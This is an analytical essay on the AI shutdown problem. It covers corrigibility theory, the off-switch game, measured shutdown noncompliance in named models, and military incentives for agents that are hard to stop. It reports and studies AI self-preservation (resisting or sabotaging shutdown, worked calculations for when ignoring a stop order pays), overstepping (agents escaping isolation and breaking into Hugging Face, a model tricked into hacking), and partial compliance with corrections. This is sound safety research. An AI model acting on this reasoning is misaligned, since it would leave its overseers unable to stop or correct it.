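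The same reasoning applies to attempts to change the robot's goal. If its programmers really wanted tea, a robot that counts cups of coffee still has a reason to stop them from reprogramming it, even if it understands that they made a mistake, because afterwards it would fetch less coffee.

The argument only applies to an agent that can take its own shutdown into account and do something about it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. It has no information about the people who could turn it off and no way to prevent them, so it cannot resist them, whatever its goals. The argument also shows only that an agent would have a reason to resist, not that it will resist. Today's language models do not simply maximise one quantity, and developers train them to follow instructions, including instructions to stop.

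### What a corrigible agent would do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, described the kind of agent that people should want instead. A corrigible agent:

- tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- does not manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage;
- preserves their ability to correct and stop it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

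Corrigibility requires more than a working off switch. An agent that always stopped on command but persuaded its programmers never to give the command would not be corrigible.

Soares and colleagues argue that if an agent were penalised for deceiving people or blocking the switch, it would still gain by resisting, so it would search for methods that the penalty did not cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerator to a toaster that burns the bread, when a sensible engineer would fix the heating element.

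Researchers therefore looked for a goal that gives the agent no reason to resist shutdown. Suppose an agent expects to score 10 if it finishes its work. If it scores only 4 when somebody presses its shutdown button, it has a reason to prevent the press. If it scores 15, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving so badly that its programmers panic. A score of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the score it expects from finishing its work changes.

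Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a way to keep the two sides equal, known as *utility indifference*. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives a correction to its score:

correction = expected score if nobody presses the button − expected score for shutting down.

An agent with this correction shuts down when told to, and it will not give up anything to make a shutdown more or less likely. But Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in the version they tested.

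One problem is that the agent will not make any effort to keep the shutdown button useful. Suppose it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey the button took even slightly more work, the agent would not bother, because the correction to its score makes up for any points it would lose by shutting down badly.

The other fault is that the correction can give the agent a reason to get itself shut down whenever it receives bad news. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. Now suppose it can build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the correction raises the score after a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm,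 because it then scores 10 either way, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. A more powerful agent might do something destructive after bad news so that people would shut it down.

Soares and colleagues thought that calculating the expected score differently might fix the second fault, but the first looked harder. They concluded that nobody yet had a satisfactory solution, even to this simplified problem.

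### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley's paper makes it less likely that the difficulty was just Soares and colleagues' choice of formula, because its results cover a much wider class of agents. Thornley defines the *shutdown problem* as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show why these requirements conflict.

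Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to stop anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers the button to be pressed will try to make that happen. The obvious remedy is to build an agent with no preference either way.

The second theorem shows why such an agent is hard to build. A useful fact-finding agent should prefer finding more facts to finding fewer, at least between runs of the same length. Suppose it can run for a short or a long time and find from zero to five facts in either case, which gives 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run, it must prefer four facts in a short run to two in a long run, because it prefers four facts to three when both runs are short. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run, so there are at most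 six ties. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, the agent has a preference about how long it runs, and so about whether the button is pressed.

The third theorem says that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to tamper with the button. A useful agent has to be patient, in the sense that it will give up something now for a larger gain later. If it would give up 50 facts today to find 101 tomorrow, it would also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding those 101.

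Developers could train an agent to dislike tampering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts this would be enough, because the agent might learn to avoid only the tampering methods that came up in training. Its dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. Nobody understands AI systems well enough to rule out either possibility.

The theorems apply only to agents that meet certain conditions, so the problem might still be solved by building an agent that breaks at least one. Thornley was exploring one of these conditions further, *completeness*, which requires the agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. People often break it. Someone who cannot choose between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician will probably still be unable to choose if the musician's pay rises by £100 a year, but if they were exactly indifferent,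 the extra £100 would settle the choice. An agent that had no preference between short and long runs, in the way that this person has none between the careers, could care about finding more facts in a run of any given length without caring how long the run was. But in 2024 Thornley had not found any condition that developers could clearly train a useful agent to break and whose breach would clearly keep the agent easy to shut down.

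Goldstein and Robinson take almost the opposite approach in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). They propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped human control it would, in principle, turn itself off. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might manipulate people into stopping it, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is less serious than it looks. The design would still be unsuitable for machines that must keep running, such as ventilators.

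### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to make the agent treat a shutdown as useful information. In their game, a robot works for a person but is unsure what that person wants. The robot can carry out a planned action at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the action has a 90% chance of gaining the person 10 and a 10% chance of costing the person 20. If the robot acts regardless, the expected result is

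0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

If it waits, and the person judges correctly, the good actions go ahead and the bad ones do not:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Switching itself off is worth 0, so the robot waits. It leaves the off switch alone because the person will use it only to prevent a loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot with the right aim never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and does better if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. This benefit depends on the person's judgement. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, whether or not the action was good, waiting would be worth only 3.5.

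Real people make mistakes. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, in which a big red off switch would be irresponsible. Suppose that the person in the game stops every bad action but also wrongly stops a share *q* of the good ones. Waiting is then worth

9 × (1 − *q*).

This falls below 7 once *q*, the share of good actions the person wrongly stops, exceeds 2/9, or about 22%. Above that limit, a robot whose only goal is to help will do better, by its own estimate, if it ignores the switch. If the person also misses half of the bad actions, the limit drops to about 11%.

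An engineer deciding whether to guard a switch makes the same comparison. Here wrongful stops lose 9*q* on average and blocking stops loses 2, so resisting is better when 9*q* is more than 2. But other people can check an engineer's figures before the machine runs, whereas the robot acts on its own. If it is overconfident and puts the chance of a bad action at 1% instead of 10%, it expects 9.7 from acting and 9.9 × (1 − *q*) from waiting, so it will override anyone who wrongly stops more than about 2% of good actions.

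The paper treats human error a little differently, by assuming that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The chance that the person lets an action proceed is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)),

where *U* is what the person stands to gain and *β* measures how error-prone the person is. With *β* = 5, the person in the example wrongly stops about 12% of good actions and lets through about 2% of bad ones. Waiting is worth 7.9, so the robot still defers. With *β* = 10, those figures rise to 27% and 12%, waiting is worth only 6.3, and the robot acts on its own.

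A designer could make the robot defer more often by making it less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, particularly if it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance. A robot has less reason to allow a shutdown if it is too certain and expects the person to be irrational, but one that is too uncertain keeps asking and gets little done. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when the person first communicates a preference but is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

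### What the game leaves out

The game has a single round, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, get the information there, and then decide for itself whether to stop. They also leave out the possibility that the robot misleads the person about its plan. The person at the switch is always the authorised operator, so the robot never has to check who gave the order, as it would if an enemy could forge one.

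The game's biggest assumption is that the robot's uncertainty is about the right thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error in the robot's model of what people value can remove its reason to obey. In an earlier example from Soares and colleagues, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to work out what satisfies them. The agent might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people by turning it off. It would be completely sure of the mistaken goal, even while unsure which drug to use. The game's guarantee fails when designers have made an error like this, which is when an off switch is most valuable.

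### What current models do

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven AI models responded to requests to stop that were inserted into records of software work. The study ran 63,000 tests on three sets of tasks, and the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of tests on the respective sets. Rates for individual models ranged from zero to 11.7%.

Critics of earlier experiments objected that ambiguous instructions could explain such results, because a model told both to finish a job and to stop may not be able to tell which order takes priority. When one group of researchers repeated an earlier test with instructions that gave stopping priority, the resistance disappeared. In a separate follow-up, the original experimenters' own clearer wording reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

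The new results partly support the critics. In the main tests, the models knew who the authorised operator was, had a clear way to stop, and could check whether a request was genuine. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests that named no trusted operator and gave the models no way to check a request. Separately, they hid fake stop requests in files that the models read while working. The table gives the results for one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.

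| Model | Did not comply, with a way to check | Did not comply, without one | Fake requests that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

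When models couldn't check whether a shutdown request was genuine, those that obeyed genuine requests tended to obey fake ones too, and those that ignored fake requests often ignored the real operator. Fable 5, for example, almost never obeyed a fake request but ignored genuine ones in 23% of tests. When it could check, it complied every time on these tasks. A model that ignores an unverified order may just be cautious, so the figures in the middle column are weak evidence about self-preservation.

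In tests based on real programmers' sessions, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender does not explain every failure. The most common reason the models gave was that the task came first, which fits Omohundro's argument without requiring any general drive to survive. But in almost a fifth of the failures, the model agreed to stop and then chose the option to postpone, which looks more like confusion. The reasons a model gives may also not be the real causes of its behaviour.

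Low rates of noncompliance can still matter to a company with many agents. If it told 1,000 of them to stop and 1.4% did not comply, 14 would still be running. Repeating the order might stop most of those, but Biyani and colleagues recorded the response to only one request at a time. They also did not test whether a model would try to stop its operator from sending the request, or how it would behave if it had acquired a harmful goal in training. Companies have since released newer models, which may do better or worse.

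Qwen had the highest rate on two of the three sets of tasks when it could check requests. Anyone can download Qwen and run it on a decentralised network, where there might be no other way to switch off an agent that ignored a request to stop.

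## Will military use lead to AI agents that resist shutdown?

The models in the shutdown tests were doing ordinary software work, and their operators had no enemies. A military agent would work among people who want to stop it. No armed force appears to have asked publicly for an AI agent that disobeys its own commanders, but one might end up with such an agent through a series of decisions that each seem reasonable:

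1. Among adversaries, an off switch is a target.
2. Designers will therefore weaken or guard it.
3. Guarding it in an AI agent means letting the agent judge whether a stop order is genuine.
4. An agent trained to refuse false orders may refuse true ones.
5. Rivalry punishes the side that keeps the switch simple.

Experience with older machines supports the first two steps fairly well. The third is the weakest, because something other than the agent can often check the order. There is hardly any direct evidence about the fourth, and the fifth depends on how much commanders value weapons that obey.

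### Why an enemy would attack the switch

Jammers already stop drones by cutting their radio links, and AI gives an enemy more ways to attack. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists corrupted training data, misleading inputs, electronic warfare and manipulation of a system's behaviour. It warns that these can turn reliance on autonomy into "a targetable vulnerability". The digital rights group EFF (2018) argued that attackers had the advantage over defenders in cybersecurity, so military AI would have to run on insecure computers until that changed.

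An attacker who can reach an agent's controls may prefer to use the agent rather than switch it off. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a cyberattack on about thirty organisations that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers convinced a model that it was part of an authorised defensive exercise, and it then did most of the hacking. If an enemy takes over a military agent like this, its owners will urgently want their off switch to work.

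An enemy can try to stop an agent or take it over, and stopping it is often easier. The off switch is therefore a real target, but the presence of an enemy is also a reason to keep a switch that works.

### How designers have guarded switches before

Designers of earlier systems usually tried to lock out one party while leaving another a way to intervene.

| System | Whom the designers meant to lock out | Authorised way to stop or override it | What went wrong |
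|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit door | Hijackers | An emergency code, which a pilot inside could block | A co-pilot locked out his captain and crashed, killing 150 people |
| Bank card processor | Thieves | None needed, because it shuts itself down | Cold or a dead battery can destroy its keys |
| Perimeter | An enemy that killed the Soviet leaders | It stood down if the general staff were still in contact | No known accident, but another country's attack could mislead it |
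| CrowdStrike's Falcon | Intruders | The customer's central control system | A faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers |
| LoJack | Laptop thieves | The owner can have it deactivated | Spies used an altered copy |
| Drone that attacks without a link | Jammers | Usually none after launch | Three civilians died in Zaporizhzhia, and no pilot could have turned the drone away |

Most of these designers kept some way for the right person to intervene. The trouble usually came from a source they had not guarded against, such as a licensed pilot or the software's own supplier.

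The bank card processor is a counterexample to the second premise, because its designers made it stop more readily in response to the threat of attack. A commander might likewise want a captured AI agent to shut down. The premise therefore fits systems that would be worse to interrupt than to lose to capture, such as air defences during a raid.

Many systems are also hard to stop because of neglect. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop would have been possible, incidents involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means to carry it out. The incidents come from a public database and probably include few military ones, but they suggest that neglect could produce many agents that are hard to stop, even without an arms race.

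### Who checks the order?

A guarded switch has to distinguish the authorised operator from everyone else. If an AI agent receives the order to stop as a written instruction, the agent itself has to make that distinction. Perez, a law professor, points out that even a firmly worded instruction is "only another consideration the model weighs".

But an order to stop does not have to go through the model. When a model "sends" an email, it only writes a request, which a separate program with access to the email account carries out. Whoever controls that program can cancel its passwords or cut its connection, and then nothing the model writes will have any effect. The program can also check a code before accepting a stop order, as the locks on nuclear weapons do before arming, so the model does not have to judge the order.

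In a Modern War Institute article, Oktenli recommends something similar for weapons. Oktenli argues that a mechanism outside the AI should decide whether an action is authorised, because an enemy who can persuade a model to drop its restraint cannot persuade a separate device. Before a serious action, such as a strike that could hit civilians, the system would wait for a limited time and abort if no authorisation arrived.

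This works well for an agent on computers that its operators control, but less well for a drone behind enemy lines. If a strike needs authorisation by radio, a jammer can prevent it by blocking the message. Oktenli would let the agent take reversible steps on its own, such as moving or collecting data, so a jammed drone could still watch the enemy. An army that bought the drone to attack despite jamming would probably want it to do more.

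A capable agent may also get around controls that are outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before anyone knew whose agents they were, which OpenAI worked out four days later. This was not a case of resisting shutdown, since the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored them, but it shows that putting a control outside an agent does not guarantee that the control will work.

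Another difficulty is that commanders often want to correct an agent without stopping it. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, worries about military agents that accept a correction and then plan around it. The paper measures this with a ratio:

correction impact = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change.

In Sahoo's invented scenario, eight drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. Their commander tells them to ignore the data. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the supposed target, a correction impact of 0.4. Even if a code proved that the order was genuine, the drone could still interpret it differently from what the commander intended. If the commander gave up on correcting the drone, an outside mechanism could still shut it down.

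The third premise is therefore false as a general rule. Designers can often protect the off switch without using the agent's judgment, although they may be tempted to rely on it where communications are poor or a complete stop would be too damaging.

### Would the agent refuse a true order?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trained an agent to refuse forged stop orders and then measured how often it refused genuine ones. The closest evidence comes from Biyani and colleagues, who found that when models could not check a request, those that ignored fake requests often ignored their real operator too. Those models differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that learning to refuse forged orders causes an agent to refuse genuine ones.

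There is a statistical reason to expect military use to make agents somewhat more resistant to shutdown. Suppose an agent refuses any order that looks suspicious enough, and this blocks 80% of forged orders and 5% of genuine ones. If its designers make it more suspicious, it might block 95% of forged orders but also 20% of genuine ones. Changing the level of suspicion reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Better information, such as a way to check who sent the order, can reduce both.

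*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a theoretical result that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. This could matter in war, because a drone's sensors may detect things its commander doesn't know about. But a recall that seems mistaken based on the drone's sensor data may be a response to a report that a friendly unit has moved into the area.

Armies have long taught soldiers to act on their commander's purpose when orders cannot reach them. Matthew Corbett's essay *Commander's Intent for Machines*, in a collection from the Modern War Institute (2026), applies this idea to unmanned systems with poor communications. An agent that understands the purpose of its mission could cope better when it loses contact, but it might also distrust a recall because it conflicts with that purpose.

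*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, is a public example of asking a model to judge who is entitled to instruct it. If someone has stolen Claude, or a group inside Anthropic is bypassing the company's official processes, Claude no longer has to support their efforts to oversee and correct it. But if someone entitled to pause Claude wants to do so, it should not lie, sabotage or escape to prevent it. These instructions are compatible as long as Claude correctly judges who is legitimate. If it wrongly concluded that an impostor had taken over, it might treat a genuine stop order as illegitimate.

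Anthropic recognises that someone may deliberately deceive a model, and that a model's own reasoning may lead it to take unusual actions. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to prefer cautious steps, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. The January 2026 document sets out intentions and provides no evidence of how often a model makes this mistake. A company could also train a military model differently.

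Models have sabotaged their own shutdown in experiments, but Perez notes that the situations were artificial and that nobody knows how common this behaviour is in real use. In one set of more realistic scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time and avoided effort 26% of the time. These results don't establish that military training would make the problem worse. The fourth premise is plausible, but for now it is supported mostly by reasoning rather than experiments.

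### Does rivalry reward agents that are hard to stop?

A short passage in Small Wars Journal's *Advanced OpenAI Model Caught Sabotaging Code Intended to Shut It Down* (2025) comes close to openly making a military case for AI that resists shutdown. The article, a staff summary of a news story about the sabotage experiments, suggests that such an AI could offer "unprecedented tactical advantages". Such an AI might keep gathering intelligence or reroute communications when direct human control was compromised. But the article also describes the behaviour as potentially catastrophic in combat and calls for robust control mechanisms.

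The advantages the article lists come from being able to work without a communications link. A drone can do that and still obey every genuine order that reaches it. An army gains nothing from a drone that also ignores its commander, so the article makes a better case for autonomy than for disobedience.

In *Beyond Belief*, an essay for the US Army War College, Hill and Gerras (2024) argue that moral concerns should not limit the development of military AI that makes lethal decisions on its own. In their view, such objections have rarely prevented the development of terrible weapons, and governments are better at regulating weapons that have already spread. Waiting until then would mean fielding a weapon before anyone had agreed how to stop it, though Hill and Gerras do not call for weapons that defy their commanders.

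The Pentagon's leaders also describe a race. A Department of War (2026) AI strategy, dated 9 January, aims at "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes it as saying "This transformation is a race". According to Defense One (2026), the strategy does not mention the ethical use of AI and expresses suspicion of the idea of AI responsibility.

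Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, argues that cheap drones and AI are eroding America's technological advantage and helping smaller states and armed groups compete with it (Scharre 2026). If he is right, the pressure may grow, and a treaty between two or three great powers would not remove it. But Scharre does not think countries should respond by abandoning safeguards. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2019, he warned that the perception of a race would lead everyone to rush unsafe systems into use, which he considered a greater danger than falling behind.

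Commanders have their own strong reasons to want weapons that stop. One part of Scharre's *Army of None* is called "Runaway Gun", the soldiers' term for a machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger, endangering the people around it. Oktenli applies the same reasoning to AI in a Modern War Institute article, arguing that assurance is necessary for speed because commanders can't confidently use an autonomous system at the front if they can't limit what it may do.

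In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI that require the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Directive 3000.09 contains similar requirements. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a consultancy, reported that the Pentagon had not rescinded the principles by the end of May 2026. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026), published in the Austrian-based *Defence Horizon Journal*, recommends meaningful human control, limits built into the design, and oversight throughout a system's life.

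These interests weaken the fifth premise but do not defeat it. As an invented example, suppose an enemy can stop 20 of every 100 drones that have a simple switch, but only five of every 100 that have a guarded one. Suppose also that, for every 100 drones, the guard prevents the recall of one that is heading for the wrong target. A commander who uses the guard completes 15 more missions for each mistaken attack that nobody can call off. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whom the mistaken attack hits. A commander will probably accept very few attacks on friendly troops but might, wrongly, give less weight to foreign civilians.

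The two kinds of failure also differ in how often people see them. An army may see drones lost to jamming every day, whereas a drone may fail to obey a recall only once in thousands of flights. Designers will tend to work on the problem they see more often. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that human oversight can be expensive and can remove much of an agent's value, which lies in its ability to work alone. Rivalry could therefore produce weapons that are hard to stop even if every commander wants to be able to stop them.

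Armed forces are still deciding how to organise autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that officials had set deadlines for establishing a new American command, two months after Hegseth proposed it. Rival countries might agree on some limits, because none benefits from losing control of its own weapons. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents American and Chinese views on steps the two countries could take.

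### A drone receives a forged recall

Suppose commanders send 100 drones on separate attacks and later recall two. The enemy sends a forged recall to 20 of the others, and the drones cannot tell forged recalls from real ones. If the drones obey every recall, the enemy stops 20 attacks, but if they ignore every recall, the two attacks that commanders called off go ahead.

Ignoring recalls is better only if an unwanted attack is less than ten times as bad as a lost mission. An attack may be far worse than that if the commander has just learned that the target is a school bus. But the case for ignoring recalls grows stronger as the enemy forges more of them. If the enemy finds that forgery works, it will try it on all 98 of the other drones, and ignoring recalls will then be better unless an unwanted attack is at least 49 times as bad as a lost mission.

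Now suppose each drone checks a code, and only one forgery in 100 gets through. The enemy's 98 attempts will stop about one mission, and both genuine recalls will still work if they arrive. The designers have protected the off switch, as the second premise predicts, but with a simple code check that doesn't require the AI to judge anyone's honesty.

The enemy can still jam a genuine recall, so that the drone never receives it and carries on. Limiting how long the drone may search would help. If the enemy steals the codes, the army will lose missions until it changes them, but being able to call off a strike is usually worth that loss.

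### An intruder gives the order with a real password

An AI agent is defending a military network. An intruder who has stolen an administrator's credentials tells it to stop, and the code check accepts the order. If the agent obeys, the intruder can work undisturbed.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an impostor got an AI agent to shut down and delete its files, although agents in the same study rejected other false claims of authority. A few such cases on a military network would give designers a strong reason to train agents to be suspicious of shutdown orders.

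The agent's one useful clue in this example is that it has detected an attack. But it may have mistaken ordinary activity for an attack and begun disconnecting computers that people need, in which case a real administrator would be trying to stop it. Suppose that over five years administrators stop the agent 250 times, mostly for maintenance but five times because it has made this mistake, and an intruder tries to stop it once. If the agent refuses whenever it detects an attack, it will refuse six orders, five of them from administrators.

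Refusing to shut down would still be the better policy if a successful intrusion were more than five times as harmful as an agent that nobody could stop, as it might be on some networks. But the agent's evidence is least reliable when the agent has gone wrong, which is when its operators most need to stop it.

A second person could confirm the order, so the agent would not need to judge it. But if the intruder had also taken over the central control system, there might be no trustworthy person or device to ask in time. The third premise is strongest in this situation, because the agent's own judgment might be the only protection left.

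### A commander gives the order at gunpoint

In the last case, the commander of an air-defence unit is forced at gunpoint to order its AI agent to shut down, using the correct code. Authentication cannot help, because both she and the code are genuine, even though she does not want the agent to obey.

If an agent may refuse a shutdown order because its commander's voice is strained or enemy aircraft seem to be approaching, it may also refuse a frightened commander who has just realised that the aircraft are friendly. An agent allowed to decide what its commander really wants could use that permission whenever it disagreed with her.

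Designers could train an agent to question orders to attack but obey every authenticated order to stop. If the gunman makes the commander order an attack, a suspicious agent can decline. Anthropic similarly holds that a model can always satisfy the company's absolute prohibitions by refusing to act. If the training worked, the agent would learn to refuse false orders without becoming harder to shut down, contrary to the fourth premise.

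If the agent always obeys shutdown orders, a gunman can switch off the air defences. Armed forces can reduce this danger by dividing authority among several people or by letting another headquarters restart the system, much as they try to make nuclear weapons always work for a legitimate leader and never for anyone else. But if missiles are only a minute away, another headquarters may not have time to act. The designers would then have to decide beforehand whether to accept losing the defences or let the agent overrule a genuine order from its own commander.
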